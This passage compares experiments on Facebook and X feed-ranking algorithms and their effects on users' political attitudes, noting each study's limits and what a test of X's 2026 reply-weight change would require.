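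Facebook's 2020 experiment also moved people from a ranked feed to a chronological one, and it found no significant change in political attitudes. Such an experiment can show what happens when a platform switches its algorithm off, but it may miss effects the algorithm has already had.

Both X experiments found that the algorithm changed the political content people saw. Milli and colleagues found more partisan and hostile posts, while Gauthier and colleagues found more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. But they measured different effects on readers. Milli and colleagues found that people had a worse opinion of the other side just after reading a post, and Gauthier and colleagues found a change in policy priorities after seven weeks, so the second result doesn't confirm the first.

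Seven weeks is also short compared with the years that many people spend on X. Both experiments compared whole feeds, so neither isolates the effect of a particular weight, and both took place in 2023, before Phoenix. To learn how the lower reply weight of 2026 affects people's opinions, X would have to give randomly chosen users the old weight and keep everything else the same.
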